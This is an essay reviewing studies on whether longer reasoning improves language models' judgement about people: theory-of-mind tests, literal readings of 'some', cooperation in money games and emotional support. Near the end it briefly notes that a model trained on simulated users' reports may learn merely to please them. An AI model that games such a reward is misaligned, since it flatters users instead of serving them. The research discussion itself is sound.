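These experiments vary how long a model thinks, not how fast it runs. But faster hardware would let a model do more thinking before a reply was due, so they help show whether that extra thinking would be worth having. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o1 took about 26 seconds on average to decide in simple money games, while GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first, took under two. On hardware 100 times faster, o1 would need about a quarter of a second, close to the usual gap between turns in a conversation.

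These studies have two common weaknesses. The first is that many compare a reasoning model with a different model that doesn't reason. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) points out that such models also differ in size, training data and safety training. Comparing the same model at different levels of reasoning avoids this problem. The second weakness is that the reasoning effort setting is a crude way to control how long a model thinks. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that the setting changed the length of the thinking only modestly, so when two settings give the same results, the model may have thought for about as long in both.

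### The gain on calculation

Extra thinking clearly helps with calculation. In *GIM*, a study from Meta, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) wrote 820 new problems and tested 11 models on them at several levels of thinking. They scored each model at each level on a single scale of ability, and the best and worst scores were about three units apart.

Moving from low to medium thinking raised ability by an average of 0.37 units on quantitative problems and 0.31 on logical ones. Moving from medium to high added another 0.22 and 0.26, respectively. The smallest gain from low to medium was 0.17, on problems whose answers had to meet constraints such as a required format. The gains eventually ran out, and one of the strongest models improved by only 0.01 units beyond high thinking.

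None of the problem types in GIM is about feelings or relationships. The closest is "Language & Intent", which includes working out what a text means, and it wasn't among the types that gained most at the first step.

### Keeping track of who believes what

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models three tests of theory of mind. The hardest test, HiToM, uses stories in which people enter a room, move an object from one container to another and leave at different times, and some of them lie. Some questions only ask where the object is. The hardest questions nest four beliefs, as in "Where does Lucas think Lily thinks Jacob thinks Sophia thinks the pepper is?"

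ToMATO contains questions about what the speakers in a conversation think or feel. ToMBench uses short stories and covers a wide range of beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for eight of the models.

| Model | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.7 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 74.7 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4 | 78.2 | 76.3 |
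| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 54.9 | 74.9 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 58.6 | 73.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 68.0 | 71.4 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 55.8 | 70.5 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 48.1 | 64.8 | 72.9 |

In all four pairs, the version with reasoning scored higher on ToMBench and lower on ToMATO. On HiToM, it scored higher in two pairs and lower in the other two.

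Gong and colleagues then varied how much the models thought. On HiToM, o3 answered 83.8% of questions correctly at the lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at the highest. On the other two tests, effort made little difference. Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% on HiToM when limited to 1,500 tokens of thinking, which was higher than its score with unlimited thinking or with none. Asking models that don't normally reason to think step by step also helped, probably because their reasoning was short.

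The multiple-choice format caused part of the trouble. HiToM questions can list 15 containers as possible answers, and reasoning models tended to go through the list looking for a reason to choose each one. When Gong and colleagues removed the options and asked for the answer directly, DeepSeek-R1 improved from 54.9% to 69.1%. Qwen3-8B improved by about 15 points with thinking on but got worse with it off. Ana might make the same mistake if she listed a dozen possible motives for her brother's remark and looked for evidence of each, because checking so many would make her more likely to find one that only seems to fit.

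But some of the harm may come from how the researchers ran the tests. Where they could, they limited each model's output to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster at that length, so the limit may often have cut it off before it answered. This could also explain why limiting the thinking helped, because the model then had to stop thinking and answer. Qwen3-32B did best on HiToM with a thinking limit of 2,000 tokens, just under the cut-off.

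Gong and colleagues don't rule this out. If it explains most of the drop, the models were running out of time more than they were reasoning badly. But it can't explain all the errors, because the researchers read the chains of thought behind wrong answers and found reasoning mistakes, such as assuming that a character knew about a move that happened after he had left the room.

HiToM also has little to do with feelings. It tests whether a model can keep track of who was in the room at what time, which is more like a logic puzzle. On ToMBench's questions about emotions, the reasoning version scored higher in all five comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.8 percentage points. Results on ToMATO's emotion questions were mixed.

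de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, got a more favourable result from a much smaller experiment. They rewrote familiar theory-of-mind stories so that a model couldn't rely on remembering the usual answer. Anthropic's Claude earned 10 points out of 14 with thinking on and 7 with it off. In one story, Jake fills a shoebox with toys, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake would read his own label and believe that the box held shoes. It corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

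Thinking didn't help with another of the stories. Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is at school. The flower is in plain view, so Adu should see it when Adu comes home. But in its chain of thought, Claude treated the story as the classic puzzle in which someone hides an object, and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. Every model failed this story. Thinking longer gave Claude a chance to catch a careless slip about the shoebox, but it didn't lead Claude to correct its misreading of this story.

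### Taking people too literally

Suppose Ana's brother says, "Some of us visit Dad every week." That would still be literally true if all of them did. But Ana will take it to mean that some of them don't, and probably that he is talking about her.

In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how thinking affects this kind of inference in 40 open models, whose weights anyone can download, and seven closed ones. In one test, they told a model that someone had said "Some boys play" and asked whether the speaker believed that not all boys play, which is the everyday reading. Longer thinking made 30 of the 40 open models read "some" or "or" more literally. In Qwen3-32B, the share of everyday readings fell by 51 percentage points for "some" and 47 for "or". In GPT-5, it fell by 21 and 19 points between the lowest and highest reasoning effort.

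A little thinking had the opposite effect in some models. The table shows how Qwen3-8B's interpretation of the word "some" changed compared with no thinking.

| Limit on thinking | Change in everyday readings of "some" |
|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 37 points more |
| 512 tokens | 5 points more |
| 1,024 tokens | 22 points fewer |
| Until the model stops by itself | 28 points fewer |

To see when the change happened, Kou and colleagues interrupted the model's chain of thought at different points and made it answer. Qwen3-8B gave the everyday reading 52% of the time after 128 tokens, but 1% of the time by the end of its thinking. In about two-thirds of its chains of thought, the model would have given the everyday reading if stopped at some early point, but its final answer was the literal one.

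The same long thinking made models better at inferences that depend on context. For example, answering "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves" implies no without stating it. Thinking improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers and by 10.7 points on figures of speech. So a model in Ana's place that thought longer might be more likely to recognize "You only come home when you need money" as a complaint about her absence, but also more likely to miss the accusation in "Some of us visit Dad every week."

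Neither reading of "some" is strictly wrong, so the shift toward the literal reading is hard to score as an error. But it is a bad habit in conversation, where people usually want the listener to understand what they meant.

Thinking longer doesn't always shift a model's reading of "some" in the same direction. With thinking on, the two versions of DeepSeek-V4 gave the everyday reading, "some but not all", 9 and 17 points more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 21 points more often when it had to answer yes or no, but 5 points less often when it chose between three answers. This may be because Claude had to judge what the speaker believes in the yes-or-no version, but what follows from the sentence in the three-answer version.

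### Why reasoning models kept their money

Li and Shirado had models play one-off money games, 100 times each. These included the common-pool game, where paying in helps the group but costs the player, and the prisoner's dilemma, where two players face a similar choice.

| Model | Cooperated in the common-pool game | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 95% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 20% | 16% |
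| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 99% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 93% | 96% |

The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair, whereas large experiments on people found that time to think hardly changed how much they gave. But the biggest drops are between models that also differ in other ways. Claude 3.7 is the only model in the table that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning, and its cooperation fell by only a few points.

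They also tested GPT-4o by making it work through a list of steps before deciding. With 15 steps, its cooperation in the common-pool game fell from 96% to 33%. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to ensure its own self-interest, which would lead a player to keep the money however long they thought.

It is also debatable whether keeping the money shows worse judgement. In a one-round game with strangers, paying in makes sense for someone who cares about the group but not for someone who cares only about their own winnings, and both may understand the situation perfectly. The lower rates are therefore better evidence of the models' goals than of their understanding of people.

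Repeated games give clearer evidence, because selfish players can lose out too. Li and Shirado had groups of four models play ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of o1 players, which reasoned their way to keeping their points, earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, but the partners then contributed less, and groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

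A single o1 player couldn't have fixed this. The researchers also didn't tell players how many rounds there would be, only that future interactions were uncertain, so o1 had little reason to build a long relationship. Family members, by contrast, know they will see each other again. To test judgement rather than goals, researchers could tell the players that they will meet many more times and see whether those that think longer do more to build trust.

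### Knowing what to say to someone in tears

Language models do well on written tests of emotional intelligence. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models averaged 81% on five such tests, compared with 56% for the people in the original studies. One question describes a colleague who has just lost his job and starts crying ten minutes before an important meeting. Test-takers choose between responses such as listening until he calms down, cancelling the meeting to have coffee with him, and telling him they will find time later in the week.

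The reasoning model o1 averaged 84%, ahead of ChatGPT-4 at 79%, but DeepSeek-V3, which did not use reasoning, also scored 84%. The difference between o1 and ChatGPT-4, which may not have come from reasoning, also varied by test. On questions about what somebody would feel, o1 scored 85% and ChatGPT-4 scored 72%. On one of the two tests about handling another person's emotions, o1 scored higher, 83% to 75%. On the other, which includes the crying colleague, it scored lower, 74% to 82%.

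The second of those tests describes 20 situations and covers five styles of handling conflict, including compromise and avoidance. Each style is the correct answer in exactly four situations, based on a theory of when each works best. A considerate person could easily disagree with some of the answers. Like people, a model may also choose the right response on a test and still handle a real conversation badly.

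Studies that switch thinking on and off in the same model suggest that thinking helps models recognise subtle feelings. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), which tested several kinds of text, thinking helped in 12 of 14 comparisons when models had to tell many specific emotions apart, but not consistently when they only had to judge whether a review was favourable. *PerSo* (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen-3.5 on persuasive conversations. Thinking helped most with reading emotions, but made all three models slightly worse at working out what people believed and intended. *PerSo* suggests that people state their beliefs fairly openly, so extra thinking overcomplicates the task, while their emotions take more working out.

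Thinking can help a model understand a person without making it better to talk to. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) tested models from Google's Gemma 4 family in longer conversations with simulated users. Thinking made the models much better at tracking what a user really wanted when there was a long history to draw on. But ratings of qualities such as empathy changed by at most 0.1 points, and the smaller model's empathy got slightly worse.

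*JaleesBench* (2026) found much the same for spiritual companionship. It tested three models on 140 situations in which the user's faith mattered but went unmentioned, and added various kinds of pressure to each. Switching on thinking changed no model's score by more than 0.05, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 0.23 to 0.20. Thinking did help one of the models solve a logic trap that it had previously failed. *JaleesBench* concludes that the models gave poor advice because they hadn't recognised what the situation was about, and that thinking harder about a situation they had misread didn't change the advice.

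*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) found that reasoning models such as o3 scored about two points below ordinary chat models on emotional support. They did worst at holding back advice, because they kept offering more solutions to people who wanted someone to listen. The researchers first concluded that training models to reason damages this restraint, but they retracted the claim after switching thinking on and off within the same model in 11 tests and finding no effect. The o3 model may well give too much advice, but the time it spends thinking doesn't seem to be the reason.

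Thinking may also make a model's own decisions more emotional. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) measured how far an induced emotion shifted the decisions of small models. Step-by-step thinking made the shift larger in 18 of 23 models, and models built to reason also became more sensitive to emotion when thinking was turned on. Nobody knows whether anything in these models resembles anger. But the result suggests that having time to notice a mood isn't enough to make a mind correct for it, which fits what happened to the low-spirited students who spent eight minutes dwelling on their feelings.

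### A hard subject or the wrong practice

One of the two main explanations for why thinking helps models less with people than with sums is that questions about people are poorly suited to long deliberation. Gong and colleagues argue that a model can check each step of a calculation as it goes but cannot check a guess about what somebody believes. Errors then build up, and a long chain of thought can replace a correct first impression with a wrong conclusion.

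But models can also become less accurate at calculations when they think too long. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made small reasoning models keep thinking by adding the word "Wait" whenever they were about to stop. On school maths problems, one model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its thinking grew from about 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at nearly 16,000. A decline after very long thinking therefore doesn't show that a subject is social or lacks checkable steps.

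Ghosal and colleagues found that models were up to about a fifth more accurate when they worked through each problem several times separately and gave the most common answer, rather than using the extra time for one long chain of thought. A fast mind could similarly consider a hurtful remark afresh ten times and settle on the most common interpretation. As in the drift diffusion model, this would average out random errors but not a consistent misreading.

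The other explanation is that developers train reasoning models largely on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer and reward the chains of thought that led to it. Habits that help with those problems, such as testing every option and taking words in their strictest sense, could do harm in a conversation.

If that is right, practice with people should help, and some evidence suggests that it does. *RLVER* (2025) trained models with rewards based on the emotions of simulated users. Models that thought before replying improved most at finding the real problem behind what a user said and responding to deeper feelings, while those that replied directly improved most at suggesting practical steps. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) trained models to choose how much to think at each point in a social situation, and reports that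 moderate thinking before a reply helped them reach their goals.

However, practising mathematics doesn't make a model literal by itself. Kou and colleagues tested how published versions of OLMo-3 from different stages of training interpreted "some" without thinking first. The original model chose the everyday meaning 76% of the time. This fell to 40% after it learned to imitate written chains of thought, but a version that skipped that stage and practised mathematics for rewards stayed at 78%. The examples of reasoning that a model copies may therefore matter more than the mathematics.

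Even that depends on the model. In another family, Tülu-3, literal readings became dominant when developers trained the model on preferences between answers. But training a version of Qwen2.5 on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought raised its share of everyday readings from 41% to 86%. These figures measure how training changed the models' first answers, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of thinking.

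Training explains the differences between models better than the idea that deliberation generally harms judgement about people. If deliberation were the problem, thinking should do similar damage in most models, but DeepSeek-V4 became less literal when it used thinking. Better training, however, needs a reliable way to reward good judgement about people. Simulated users can report feeling better after every reply, but a model trained on those reports may learn to please simulated users. Real people might not know for months whether the advice was good.

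A brain emulation like Ana would have learned to think from her own life rather than from mathematics problems. Her life includes thousands of conversations in which she found out what people meant by "some of us". That would make her less likely than Qwen3 to spend a long pause reasoning her way to the literal meaning. But she has rarely had three minutes to think in the middle of a conversation, so she has had little practice at knowing when to stop thinking.
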